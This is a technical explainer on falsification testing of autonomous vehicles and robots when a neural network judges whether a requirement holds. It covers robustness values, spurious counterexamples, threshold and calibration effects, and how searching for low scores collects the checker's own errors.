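# Spurious counterexamples in falsification with learned perception predicates

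## Falsification, learned predicates and the four possible verdicts

Falsification is a method for testing software-controlled machines, such as cars, aircraft and robots. The system under test is the machine together with its perception, planning and control software. An engineer writes a requirement as a formula, and a program called a falsifier runs repeated simulations to find a counterexample, which is a run that breaks the requirement. Engineers use falsification when they cannot prove that a requirement always holds. For many practical systems no algorithm can decide this, but a search for failures needs only a simulator. Finding no counterexample does not prove that the requirement always holds.

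A program called the checker compares the record of each run with the formula. It usually reads distances and speeds directly from the simulator. When these numbers aren't available from a simulator, a neural network can estimate them from images. The formula then contains a learned predicate, which is a condition that a trained model evaluates, such as "a pedestrian is in the lane". Because networks make mistakes, the falsifier may miss a real crash or return one that never happened, which is called a spurious counterexample.

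### The falsification loop

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, work through the loop on a small model of a car with an automatic transmission. The requirement is that the speed must not exceed 120 during the first 20 seconds. The falsifier first chooses a scenario, which is one concrete test fixed by its parameters. Here the parameters are seven throttle settings and three brake settings, spread evenly over 50 seconds. The simulator interpolates between the settings, runs the car and records a trace of its speed. The checker turns the trace into a score, which is 120 minus the highest speed in the first 20 seconds. As long as the score is positive, the search algorithm uses it to choose the next ten settings. With full throttle at the first three settings and none afterwards, the speed peaks at 119.6 in the first 20 seconds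 and the score is +0.42, a near miss. Full throttle throughout gives a score of −0.21, which makes that scenario a counterexample.

When the system under test has sensors, the simulator also generates their inputs. If the car brakes, the next camera image shows the obstacle at a different distance than it otherwise would have. A test runs in closed loop when the system's actions change what it senses next. In such a test, a single wrong detection may do no harm because the next frame corrects it, or it may delay braking enough to cause a collision.

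Feeding the score back helps most on hard requirements. On the speed limit above, random sampling found no counterexample in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each, while FReaK, the best tool in a 2025 competition, needed 4.8 simulations on average. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues had a large language model propose the inputs, with the names "throttle" and "brake" in the prompt, and its first proposal was a counterexample in all ten runs. However, under a cap of 100 simulations per run, their tool found no counterexample for four of the 21 requirements they tried.

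### A formula and its robustness value

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for requirements on quantities that change over time. For example, the formula G(dist(t) > 0) means that a car never touches the obstacle ahead of it. Here dist(t) is the gap between them in metres, and G, for "globally", means "at every moment".

A yes-or-no answer cannot guide a search, because a run that ends a few centimetres from the obstacle and one that ends 50 metres away both satisfy the formula. STL therefore also assigns each formula a number, its robustness value. A positive value measures how far the trace is from violating the formula, and a negative value means that the trace violates it. A basic condition of the form h ≥ 0 has the value h. "Not" flips the sign, and "and" takes the smaller of two values. G takes the smallest value over its time window, while F ("eventually") takes the largest.

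Here is a trace of five steps, with a second row for a stricter requirement, that the gap never falls below 5 metres.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dist(t), in metres | 20 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| dist(t) − 5 | 15 | 7 | 1 | −2 | −1 |

The robustness value of G(dist(t) > 0) is min(20, 12, 6, 3, 4) = 3, so the trace satisfies the formula with 3 metres to spare. For G(dist(t) ≥ 5), the value is min(15, 7, 1, −2, −1) = −2, so the same trace is a counterexample. In both cases the step at 3 seconds alone sets the value, and a larger gap at any other step would not change it.

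If the formula has no margin and the simulator never records a gap below zero, a collision scores exactly 0 and the value cannot become negative. Either the simulator has to record overlap between the two bodies as a negative gap, or the requirement needs a margin. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) write their requirement with a margin τ, as G(dist(t) ≥ τ), and set τ to 5 metres in their illustration.

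The min and max operations give the score kinks and many local minima as the scenario's parameters vary, so falsifiers mostly use derivative-free optimizers. With a learned predicate, the network's output, such as a confidence score minus a threshold, replaces h, and the min and max operations apply to it as they would to a distance in metres.

### Three places for a network

The paper by Dreossi and colleagues is about a car with automatic emergency braking. A camera supplies images, a neural network classifies what is in them, and a controller brakes if there is an obstacle ahead. The same car can illustrate every place a network may appear in a test.

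When the network runs in the car, as it did in the engineers' setup, the checker can compute dist(t) from the simulator's own positions. If the network then fails to recognize a parked vehicle, the car does not brake and hits it, and the checker reports a violation. The report is correct even though the network was wrong, because the collision did happen in the simulation. This is a perception-caused failure, the kind the engineers wanted the tool to find.

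*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a simulated car had to steer around a disabled vehicle and some traffic cones blocking the road. A network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began to change lanes when the estimate fell below 15 metres. The falsifier could vary the positions of the objects, the colour of the disabled vehicle, and the car's cruising speed and reaction time. It found that the network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. The detector dates from before 2019, and current ones may well handle orange cars, but the structure of the example does not depend on that.

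In another setup, the car has a radar that never errs, and the network is in the checker instead, where it estimates dist(t) from roadside camera footage. The car stops 6 metres from the obstacle, which satisfies the 5-metre requirement, but glare in one frame makes the network estimate the gap at 2 metres. The score is −3, and the falsifier falsely reports a counterexample. The opposite error can also occur. If the car stops at 3 metres but the network estimates the closest gap at 7, the run passes despite violating the requirement.

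Finally, suppose the car and the checker each use their own network, as is usual when a company tests a camera-guided car on real roads and labels the recordings by machine afterwards. A negative score could then mean that either the car or the checker needs repair. A worse problem is that, if both networks learned from similar images, they may both fail on the same unusual obstacle, so that the car drives into it and the checker passes the run. The checker is then most likely to make errors where the car is most dangerous, and its average accuracy on ordinary footage gives little warning of this.

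### The table of verdicts

Ground truth is the state of the scene as the simulator or a trusted measurement records it. ρ is the robustness value computed on ground truth, and ρ̂ is the value the checker computes. Comparing their signs gives four verdicts, shown here with the 5-metre requirement and invented figures for the closest gap.

| | Requirement violated on ground truth (ρ < 0) | Requirement holds on ground truth (ρ ≥ 0) |
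|---|---|---|
| **Checker reports a violation (ρ̂ < 0)** | Confirmed violation (true gap 3 m, estimate 2 m) | Spurious counterexample (true gap 6 m, estimate 2 m) |
| **Checker reports none (ρ̂ ≥ 0)** | Missed hazard (true gap 3 m, estimate 7 m) | Correct pass (true gap 8 m, estimate 9 m) |

When the checker reads the simulator's state directly and evaluates the formula correctly, ρ̂ equals ρ, and the only possible verdicts are the two on the diagonal, "correct pass" and "confirmed violation". This holds even if the car contains a network. The network can change a run's verdict from "correct pass" to "confirmed violation" by causing a crash, but it cannot produce a spurious counterexample.

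Two cases do not fit the table well. The first is a hazard in a scenario that the falsifier never simulates. It has no trace and so no cell, but it belongs with the missed hazards because engineers do not learn about it in either case. The second is accidental agreement, as when a checker reports a collision with a shadow at second 1 of a run in which the car hits a post at second 4. Both signs are negative, so the violation counts as confirmed, but an engineer who studies the moment the checker flagged will examine the shadow instead of the real collision.

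Spurious counterexamples are also more likely to be noticed than missed violations. Someone will probably look at a reported counterexample, and a person watching the replay can often tell within a minute that the car stopped in time, but few people replay runs that passed.

Confirmed violations divide further by cause. In a perception-caused failure, the car's own detections were wrong, and with correct ones it would have met the requirement. The usual test is ground-truth replay, which reruns the failing scenario with the simulator's state in place of perception's output. Other confirmed violations come from a planner that picks too small a gap, a controller that brakes too gently, or a scenario in which no good outcome was possible. Dreossi and colleagues also simulated variations on a real accident in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2017, in which a turning car hit an autonomous one at an intersection.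 Two lanes of stopped traffic hid each car from the other until just before the impact. No improvement to an image classifier would have helped, so they measured how much warning the car would have needed from a "smart intersection".

### Why anyone uses a learned checker

Reading the state from the simulator and keeping networks out of the checker is a sound way to avoid these risks when a simulator exists and the requirement is about distances. This approach fails in two kinds of situation.

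Often there is no state to read. A dashcam recording consists of pixels, with no accompanying list of objects and positions. The same holds for video from a generative model, which can show a pedestrian without storing the pedestrian's coordinates. Physical tests lie in between, since engineers can measure the ground truth with instruments. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a real autonomous car against a pedestrian dummy at a closed facility in California, and reconstructed events from GPS beacons, the car's logs and data from the hardware that moved the dummy. This method works for one dummy on a closed road but not for a city, where nobody can fit a beacon to every cyclist.

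Some conditions have no formula, even when the full state is known. Subtraction is enough to check that "the gap is above 5 metres", but "the pedestrian is about to cross" or "the robot is handling the patient roughly" can't be defined in coordinates, and a model trained on human judgements may be the only practical way to evaluate it. Dreossi and colleagues call it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a formal specification for a perception component, which would mean defining a pedestrian in pixels. They avoid the problem by specifying the behaviour of the whole car, which can be done in terms of distance. A learned checker brings the problem back, because its verdict depends on a perception component for which nobody has a specification.

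### What ground truth depends on

"Truth" in the table is relative, first of all to the wording of the requirement. In the near miss of the transmission example, the car exceeded 120 shortly after second 20, but the run still satisfies the formula because the window had closed. The five-step trace above satisfies one formula and violates another. If an engineer finds a "correct pass" alarming, the checker may be working correctly and the formula may be too weak.

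Spurious counterexamples can also arise from how coarsely a tool samples time, even when no neural network is involved. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, describe a yearly competition of falsifiers in which a separate validation program rechecks every reported violation. Some violations reported by the tool FalCAuN failed this check. FalCAuN evaluates the formula only at discrete points, so it can report that a condition never came true when it did, briefly, between two points. The validator can also be wrong. In the previous year's edition, Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, found that it had rejected several violations on a benchmark with a neural controller, which manual inspection then confirmed. They did not have time to find the cause.

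Lastly, simulator state is ground truth only for the simulation. Fremont and colleagues took test cases from a simulated copy of their track and repeated them with the real car. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and of those that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track. This match is good enough to make simulation useful for choosing which expensive track tests to run, but a case that is unsafe in simulation may be safe on the track. Even two simulations of the same test case differed somewhat, because the car's software was not deterministic. Each verdict in the table therefore applies to a single trace, and a second run of the same scenario may produce a different verdict.

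### VerifAI and Scenic

VerifAI, the toolkit used for the traffic-cone example, illustrates the structure of a falsifier for systems with perception. It has four parts and treats the simulator as an external black box that receives a configuration and returns a trace.

The first step is to define the space of scenarios. VerifAI searches over semantic parameters, which are variables with a meaning in the scene, such as a car's position or colour. Searching over pixels would be infeasible because, as Dreossi and colleagues note in the braking paper, there are 256 to the power of 1,800,000 possible colour images of 1000 by 600 pixels, nearly all of them noise. The user can list the parameters' ranges or write a program in Scenic, a companion language. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes and, according to the Scenic documentation, can also define how other road users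 act over time. In the program for the Tempe accident, one line places a stopped car at a point on its lane with a random sideways shift of up to half a metre, and another places a second car 5 to 8 metres behind it.

A sampler then picks concrete scenes. Some samplers ignore the results of earlier runs, such as uniform random sampling or the Halton sequence, which covers the space more evenly than random sampling. Others, such as Bayesian optimization, use earlier scores to decide where to look next. After the simulation, a monitor scores the trace. By default it takes a formula in metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL, but the user may also supply an objective function or any executable code. A learned checker could be supplied this way without changing the rest of the tool. VerifAI stores the counterexamples in an error table, with a row for each counterexample and a column for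 each semantic parameter, and looks for patterns such as a recurring colour. It can also use the counterexamples to create new training images. If the checker were unreliable, some of the table's entries would be the checker's own mistakes, and the patterns found in the table would reflect those mistakes.

### Falsifiers in use in 2025 and 2026

VerifAI and Scenic are both still maintained. PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists a VerifAI release of May 8, 2026 and a Scenic release of May 7. For general-purpose falsifiers, the best evidence of activity is participation in the ARCH-COMP competition, but it is an unreliable sign of maintenance. For example, the 2026 figures for Ψ-TaLiRo repeat those of 2025 because its team submitted nothing new.

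| Tool | How it chooses the next input | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIsTEO | Searches a fast approximation of the system, then refines it | yes | yes |
| ATheNA | Simulated annealing on the robustness value mixed with a hand-written score | yes | yes |
| CRLFal | Reinforcement learning | no | yes |
| FalCAuN | Learns an automaton from the system and checks it exhaustively | yes | yes |
| FlexiFal | Decision tree that predicts the robustness value | yes | yes |
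| ForeSee | Tree search over the parts of the formula | yes | yes |
| FReaK | Linear approximation of the dynamics, solved for the least robust run | yes | no |
| GLLMPro | Large language model proposes batches of inputs | no | yes |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | Bayesian optimization | yes | yes |

Several of these tools contain learned models, but their role differs from all three in the braking example. The model proposes inputs or stands in for a slow simulator, and the real simulator and an ordinary formula then determine the verdict. A bad proposal therefore wastes a simulation but doesn't make the verdict wrong. The word "spurious" can mislead here, because in both competition reports it describes a failure that appears on the approximate model and disappears on the original one. The tools detect such failures because they run the original anyway, whereas with a learned predicate there may be no original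 to run.

Some of the competition's benchmarks include neural networks, such as the controllers for a levitating magnet and a steam condenser, but these networks are part of the system under test. No benchmark has a camera, and every requirement is a formula over recorded signals such as speed, altitude or pressure. The rankings therefore measure how quickly a tool finds violations when there is no doubt whether the basic conditions hold. They don't measure how the same search algorithms behave when a network judges whether those conditions hold.

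## How a network's output becomes a predicate with a robustness value

A neural network rarely produces a robustness value directly, so engineers have to construct one from the network's output. How they construct it affects both the verdict and the direction of the search.

### From an image to a margin

An object detector is a network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes. Each box has a class, such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for that class. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, print a detector's complete output for six consecutive frames, 0.04 seconds apart, from KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. The detector, SqueezeDet, dates from about 2017, so its error rate is a poor guide to that of current detectors, which still return the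 same kind of list.

The picture shows what appears to be one person near the middle. SqueezeDet labels this person a cyclist in one frame, a pedestrian in two, and both at once in the other three, with the pedestrian's box inside the cyclist's. Suppose the strip between pixels 450 and 750 is the car's lane. To evaluate "a pedestrian is in the lane", the checker first discards every box that lies outside the strip or isn't labeled a pedestrian. It then takes the highest remaining score, because one pedestrian is enough to make the condition true and "or" takes the larger of two values. Finally, it subtracts a threshold to get the margin.

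| Frame | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest pedestrian score in the strip | 0.63 | none | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Margin with threshold 0.5 | 0.13 | −0.50 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Margin with threshold 0.7 | −0.07 | −0.70 | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.02 |

Frame 1 has no pedestrian box, so its score in the table is 0. The robustness value of the requirement "there is never a pedestrian in the lane" is the smallest margin after the sign of each margin is flipped. This value is −0.30 with a threshold of 0.5 and −0.10 with a threshold of 0.7, so the checker reports a violation in both cases. With a threshold of 0.85 the value is +0.05, and the same six frames pass. If the person was riding a bicycle the whole time, as the nested boxes suggest, both violations are spurious.

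A strip of pixels also only roughly approximates a lane, since a person on the pavement beyond a bend may appear in it. A more careful check would project the bottom edge of the bounding box, where the feet should be, onto a map of the road, but this adds position error to the classification error.

Some requirements are about one pedestrian over time, for example that nobody stays in the lane for more than a second. The checker then has to match boxes between frames, usually with a tracker, which gives each object an identity number. In the KITTI output, pedestrian 3 has its left edge at pixel 911 in frame 2 and at pixel 541 in frame 3. Nobody moves that far in 0.04 seconds, so the tracker mixed up the numbers. The box in frame 3 that continues pedestrian 3's box from frame 2 is number 5, with its left edge at pixel 938. Comparing areas would have found this match, because the area those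 two boxes share is 63% of the area they cover together, while the two boxes numbered 3 do not overlap.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest such an overlap test for cases where the identity numbers are unreliable. The test requires the frames to be close together. Their version also requires both boxes to have the same class, so it would lose track of the person in the middle, whose class keeps changing.

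### Why a score margin is not a distance to a hazard

A distance margin of 3 means 3 metres to spare, but a score margin of 0.3 doesn't correspond to any physical amount. Between frames 3 and 4 of the KITTI output, the pedestrian score rises from 0.72 to 0.80, although a person on foot moves only about 6 centimetres in that time.

The difference matters most when one formula combines a score margin with a distance. One example is the requirement "whenever a pedestrian is in the lane, the car is at least 5 metres away". "If p then q" means "not p, or q", so the value at each moment is the larger of −m and dist − 5, where m is the detector's score minus its threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, m lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If the car hits a pedestrian whose score is 0.6, the value is max(−0.1, −5) = −0.1. If it stops 4 metres from a pedestrian whose score is 0.9, the value is max(−0.4, −1) =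 −0.4. A falsifier that minimises this value would therefore rank the second run as the worse violation, even though nobody was hurt, because the value depends only on the detector's score once the car is closer than 4.5 metres.

Engineers can rescale the two quantities to a common range, for instance by dividing the distance margin by 50 metres. This prevents one of them from always dominating, but engineers still have to choose how many metres to treat as equivalent to a 0.1 difference in confidence, and they can't determine that by measurement.

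Scores also saturate, because a detector typically maps an unbounded raw output into the range from 0 to 1, often with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A raw output of 10 gives a score of 0.99995 and a raw output of 5 gives 0.993, so the search could halve the raw output and change the margin by less than 0.01. The margin is nearly flat in this region, so an optimizer gets little guidance from it, even where the network is becoming much easier to fool. Using the raw output as the margin removes the flat region, but raw outputs, like scores, are not measured in metres.

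Calibration is a separate problem. Scores are calibrated if they match the fraction of detections that are correct, so that about 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. A detector can rank its detections well without meeting this condition. If only 60% of its detections at 0.8 are correct, a threshold of 0.8 lets through far more errors than someone reading the score as a probability would expect. Labelled images can be used to correct the scale, but even a perfectly calibrated score is only the probability that a pedestrian is present and doesn't measure how close the car came to hitting one.

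When a formula uses only one score, saturation and miscalibration do not affect the verdict as long as the threshold suits the score's scale, because minimum and maximum depend only on the order of the values. They can affect the verdict if someone sets the threshold by its face value instead. In both cases, they affect how useful the robustness value is to the search.

### Checking detections against each other

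Two specialised logics describe what a detector's output should look like over time. Many of their checks need no ground truth because they compare the output with itself.

STL works with a fixed list of signals, but the number of objects in a video changes from frame to frame. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), which dates from 2018, therefore adds "for every object" and "there is an object". It can also store the time of a frame, so a formula can compare an object now with the same object later. Arizona State University's *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles*, a patent on the method, gives each formula a real-valued quality and counts the formula as satisfied if that quality is above 0. The quality of "there is an object" is the maximum over the objects detected in the frame. Comparing scores or positions yields a finite number, but comparing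 classes yields only true or false, so a search can't use the result to tell when a "cyclist" is about to become a "pedestrian".

One formula in the patent shows how tolerant such a requirement can be. For five frames after a cyclist is detected, either it must remain a cyclist with a score above 0.6, or there must be a pedestrian with a score above 0.6 whose box is centred less than 40 pixels from the original one. The second option allows the kind of confusion found in the KITTI frames. It also combines a score with a distance in pixels. When both conditions hold, the score margin is at most 0.4, so it nearly always determines the option's robustness value. When the box is 30 pixels too far away, the value is −30 and the score has no influence.

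Hekmatnejad and colleagues introduced Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL), which extends TQTL with regions, so that a formula can refer to overlap, area and occlusion in two or three dimensions. Its verdicts are true or false, without a margin. The work was partly motivated by the fatal Uber accident in Tempe in 2018, in which several sensors detected the pedestrian but the perception system did not settle on one class for her, so the car could not predict her path. They therefore formalize a requirement that a new object receive a class within one second and then keep it. The KITTI output breaks this rule within 0.08 seconds. It also breaks a rule against sudden drops in confidence, because the cyclist's score falls from 0.75 to 0.57 in one frame.

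*PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that makes such checks while a simulation is running. One formula requires any object that scores above 0.8 and is away from the edges of the image to have been in the previous frame with a score above 0.7. Another requires an object's boxes in consecutive frames to overlap by at least 30%. With ten objects in view, a check took about half a millisecond per frame. The experiments measured only speed, not how often an alarm pointed to a real mistake.

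The most persuasive result for consistency checks comes from Hekmatnejad and colleagues, who applied a formula about occlusion to the published, human-made KITTI labels. The formula requires that if a high-confidence object disappears while away from the image borders, another object must have covered it. The check found inconsistent "largely occluded" labels in 17 of the 21 recordings. In one recording of 390 images, it flagged three frames in less than two seconds. Labels like these often serve as ground truth, so a checker sometimes disagrees with the ground truth because the labels are wrong.

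A consistent output can still be wrong. A detector that calls a shadow a pedestrian in every frame passes all of these checks. So does one that never detects a particular pedestrian, because "for every object" covers only the objects in the detector's list, and any such requirement is true of an empty list. When an object's class changes, the check shows that at least one of the two labels is wrong, but not which one. These logics are therefore good at finding unstable perception, but they cannot replace ground truth for deciding whether the car broke a rule.

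### Similarity to reference images

A detector has a fixed list of classes, which may not include "the gripper is holding the cup". *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an encoder, a network that turns an image into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Similar scenes have embeddings that are close together. An engineer supplies reference images that show the condition, and the checker measures the distance δ from the current frame's embedding to the nearest reference embedding. The predicate holds if δ is at most a threshold ε, and its robustness value is ε − δ.

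In the worked example, the predicate is "the object is not grasped" and ε is 0.409. The distances in four successive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the margin falls from 0.082 to about −0.02. "Always not grasped" has the smallest margin as its value, so it fails at the last frame, where the gripper has closed. For the pedestrian predicate, the references would be pictures of people in lanes. A frame could be close to them because it shows the same street in the same light, whether or not it contains a person.

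The predicate depends on the threshold ε, which Kapoor and colleagues set in two ways, both using runs with known labels. The first chooses the value with the highest F1 score, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts correct alarms, FP false alarms and FN misses. This score weights false alarms and misses equally. The second uses conformal prediction, a statistical method for getting guarantees from a calibration set. For each calibration run, they take the largest distance among the frames in which the condition really holds, which belongs to the hardest frame to recognize. They set ε to the kth smallest of these distances, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, n is the number of runs and α is the tolerated error. With 40 runs and α = 0.1, k is 37. The threshold then catches every frame in which the condition holds in at least 90% of new runs, if those runs come from the same source as the calibration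 runs.

This guarantee limits misses but not false alarms. Limiting misses is the safe choice if the predicate describes a hazard. If it describes a goal, as in "the robot eventually reaches the target", a generous threshold makes it easier for a failed run to pass.

The evaluation ran the method as a monitor on recorded and simulated runs, not inside a falsifier. On a simulated car with simple steering dynamics, the method agreed with ground truth in 96.5% to 98.6% of frames. These figures overstate its performance because in most frames the car is far from the region in question. For the zone the car had to avoid, precision was 0.69, so about three in ten alarms were false. For the goal region, the conformal threshold raised recall, the share of true frames detected, from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79.

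With simulated robot arms, the average F1 score was 0.817, compared with 0.790 and 0.751 for two other methods that use embeddings. Scores varied much more between tasks than between methods, with 0.961 for picking up and placing an object but only 0.593 for sorting blocks. Performance depends on whether the encoder separates the situations that the engineer wants to distinguish, which the engineer can find out only by testing.

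### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes an image and a question in ordinary language, so an engineer can ask whether a pedestrian is in the lane, or about to step into it, without collecting references or training a detector. A "yes" or "no" answer has no margin. The probability the model assigns to "yes", minus 0.5, could serve as one, but like any other score it can saturate and be miscalibrated.

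Kapoor and colleagues used such a model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as a baseline on five tasks from DROID, a collection of real robot-arm recordings. For each phase of a task, they gave the model a frame and a description of the desired behaviour and reduced its reply to true or false. Its mean F1 score was 0.390, compared with 0.813 for the embedding method. It agreed with the ground truth in 57% of frames, while the embedding method agreed in 94%. It got the order of the phases right in two of the five tasks, and the embedding method did so in four. On one task, a chain of four steps, it was slightly better than the embedding method (0.585 against 0.531).

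These results are weak evidence about vision-language models in general. Qwen2-VL-2B is a 2024 model with only two billion parameters, and much stronger models exist in 2026. The comparison also favoured the embedding method, whose encoder had been trained on DROID. The experiment does show that a model can answer questions about images fluently and still be unusable as a predicate, so anyone using a newer model should first measure its accuracy on labelled frames.

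### What temporal operators do to errors

These accuracy figures are per frame, but the falsifier uses a verdict on the whole trace. Because G takes the minimum over frames, a single false alarm is enough to turn a safe trace into a spurious counterexample.

Suppose the checker wrongly reports a hazard in 0.1% of frames, independently in each frame. A safe trace of 300 frames, which is 30 seconds at 10 frames per second, has no false alarms with probability 0.999^300, or about 0.74. "There is always no hazard" is therefore wrongly reported as violated in about 26% of safe traces of this length. For ten-minute traces, the share rises to 99.8%. Keeping it to 1% over 300 frames would require a false alarm rate of at most about one in 30,000 frames.

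Small errors in each frame can cause the problem even without outright misdetections. Suppose the true margin is a steady 0.25, and each frame adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 300 frames, the smallest measured margin is on average about 0.29 below the true margin, so a safe trace scores around −0.04.

For F ("eventually"), the maximum has the same effect in the other direction. If the checker wrongly detects the goal in 0.1% of frames, "the goal is eventually seen" is wrongly satisfied in about 26% of the traces in which the goal never appears, and the falsifier misses those violations.

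One of the DROID results shows that a formula with F ("eventually") can give the right verdict even when its predicate is imprecise. Kapoor and colleagues tested a predicate for "the gripper has released the object". Its precision was 0.162 and its recall 1.0, and it was true in almost every frame, because an open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just let go. The formula "grasp, then eventually release" still gave the right verdict in all 15 test recordings. They had selected recordings that contain a grasp followed by a release, so a predicate that is always true could hardly fail.

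A common way to reduce false alarms is to require several positive frames in a row. If three are required, the checker takes the smallest margin in each window of three consecutive frames and reports a hazard only if that margin is positive. If each frame independently has a 0.001 chance of a false alarm, the chance of falsely reporting a hazard is 0.001³, or one in a billion, for a given window and about three in ten million over 300 frames.

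Requiring several detections in a row makes short hazards easier to miss. Suppose a real hazard lasts five frames and the network detects it in each frame with probability 0.9. If one detection is enough, the checker misses the hazard in one trace in 100,000. If it needs three in a row, it misses the hazard in about one trace in eight. Hekmatnejad and colleagues mention a softer rule for class labels, which requires the right class in four frames out of five. A four-out-of-five rule for detections would miss this hazard in about one trace in twelve.

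The large gain also depends on the frames being independent, which consecutive video frames are far from being. Glare that causes an error in one frame is usually still there in the next. In the KITTI output, the pedestrian label appears in four consecutive frames, so at a threshold of 0.5 the three-frame rule still gives a violation, with a value of −0.18 instead of −0.30. At 0.7, only two consecutive frames exceed the threshold, so the rule changes the value from −0.10 to +0.02 and removes the violation.

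The next table shows the share of safe 300-frame traces that the checker wrongly reports. The false alarm rate is 0.1% of frames in every case, and only the clustering of the alarms changes.

| How false alarms occur | One frame is enough | Three in a row needed |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | 26% | 0.00003% |
| Each has a 50% chance of continuing into the next frame | 14% | 3.7% |
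| Always in bursts of ten frames | 3% | 3% |

Clustering lowers the error of the simple rule, because the same number of false frames falls into fewer traces, but it also removes most or all of the benefit of waiting for three frames. If false frames come in bursts of ten, the checker has to wait for more than ten frames, which is over a second at 10 frames per second and longer than many real hazards last. An engineer choosing the window length therefore has to measure how long the network's false alarms last, which a per-frame error rate does not show.

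## Why a search for violations collects the checker's errors

When the score depends on a neural network's output, a scenario can score low because the car is in danger or because the network is wrong, and a search for the lowest score does not distinguish between the two.

### True robustness plus error

The checker's value for a scenario x is the true robustness value plus an error:

ρ̂(x) = ρ(x) + e(x)

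If the checker's error e is negative, the run looks more dangerous than it was. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) formulates falsification as minimizing the robustness value. With a learned checker, the falsifier minimizes the true robustness plus the error, ρ + e, so it favours scenarios in which either term is very negative.

Here are four invented scenarios, with margins in metres.

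| Scenario | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True margin ρ | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Error e | +2 | −1 | −7 | +6 |
| Checker's value ρ̂ | 3 | 2 | −1 | 15 |

The falsifier reports C, which has 6 metres to spare, although A comes closest to a real violation. The four errors average zero, but the error in the selected scenario is −7. Economists call the same effect the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win.

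How much of a low score comes from error depends on how widely the errors vary compared with the true margins. Suppose the two are independent and normally distributed. The true margins have mean μ and standard deviation σ_ρ, and the errors have mean zero and standard deviation σ_e. Among scenarios with score s, the average error is then

(s − μ) · σ_e² / (σ_ρ² + σ_e²).

If μ = 10 metres, σ_ρ = 3 and σ_e = 1, a score of −1 lies 11 metres below the average, and error accounts for a tenth of that, or 1.1 metres. Scenarios with this score are safe by 0.1 metres on average, and about 46% of them are real violations. If σ_e is 3 instead, error accounts for half of the 11 metres, and only about 2% are real violations.

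### False reports under random sampling

When real hazards are rare, most reports can be false even if the sampler doesn't use the scores. Suppose 0.1% of scenarios contain a real violation, and the checker raises a false alarm on 1% of safe runs and misses 10% of violations. These rates are per run, not per frame. A million random scenarios then contain 1,000 violations, of which the checker reports 900. It also reports 9,990 of the 999,000 safe runs, so only about 8% of its 10,890 reports are real.

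Catching more violations would hardly raise the share of reports that are real, since a checker that caught every violation would still reach only 9%. For half of the reports to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%. The share also falls as the car becomes safer. If engineers repair nine out of ten hazards and keep the same checker, fewer than 1% of its reports are real.

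*Automated Discovery of Test Oracles for Database Management Systems Using LLMs* (2025) describes a real case from database testing. A tool called Argus generates pairs of database queries that should return the same result, so a difference indicates a bug in the database. In one version, a large language model judged whether the two queries were equivalent. In a sample of 20 pairs, one was not equivalent. Yet when the researchers ran this version on the database DuckDB until they had 20 bug reports, all 20 were false. An equivalent pair produces a report only if it triggers a bug, which is rare in a mature database, but a non-equivalent pair can produce one whenever the data make its queries return different results. When a formal prover judged equivalence instead, all 20 sampled pairs were equivalent.

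### More trials find larger errors

In the next example, every run is safe by a margin of four standard deviations of the checker's error, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. A single run gets a negative score with probability p = 0.0000317, so the chance of at least one false report in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table gives this chance for margins of three, four and five standard deviations.

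| Runs | Safe by 3 standard deviations | Safe by 4 | Safe by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 0.3% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 3% | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 27% | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 96% | 3% |

A checker that seems reliable in 100 trial runs can produce a false counterexample in a long campaign without becoming less accurate. The most negative error averages about 2.5 standard deviations below zero in 100 runs and about 4.4 in 100,000 runs.

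The normal distribution probably underestimates how often a neural network makes large errors. A detector that loses an object altogether makes an error far larger than its usual ones. If one scenario in 10,000 causes an error larger than any margin, the chance of at least one false report in 10,000 runs is 63%, however safe the car is.

The assumption that errors are independent is also unrealistic, but for a sampler that ignores the scores, it makes the table too pessimistic. Nearly identical scenarios produce nearly identical images, on which the network probably makes the same error, so 10,000 similar scenarios amount to far fewer independent trials.

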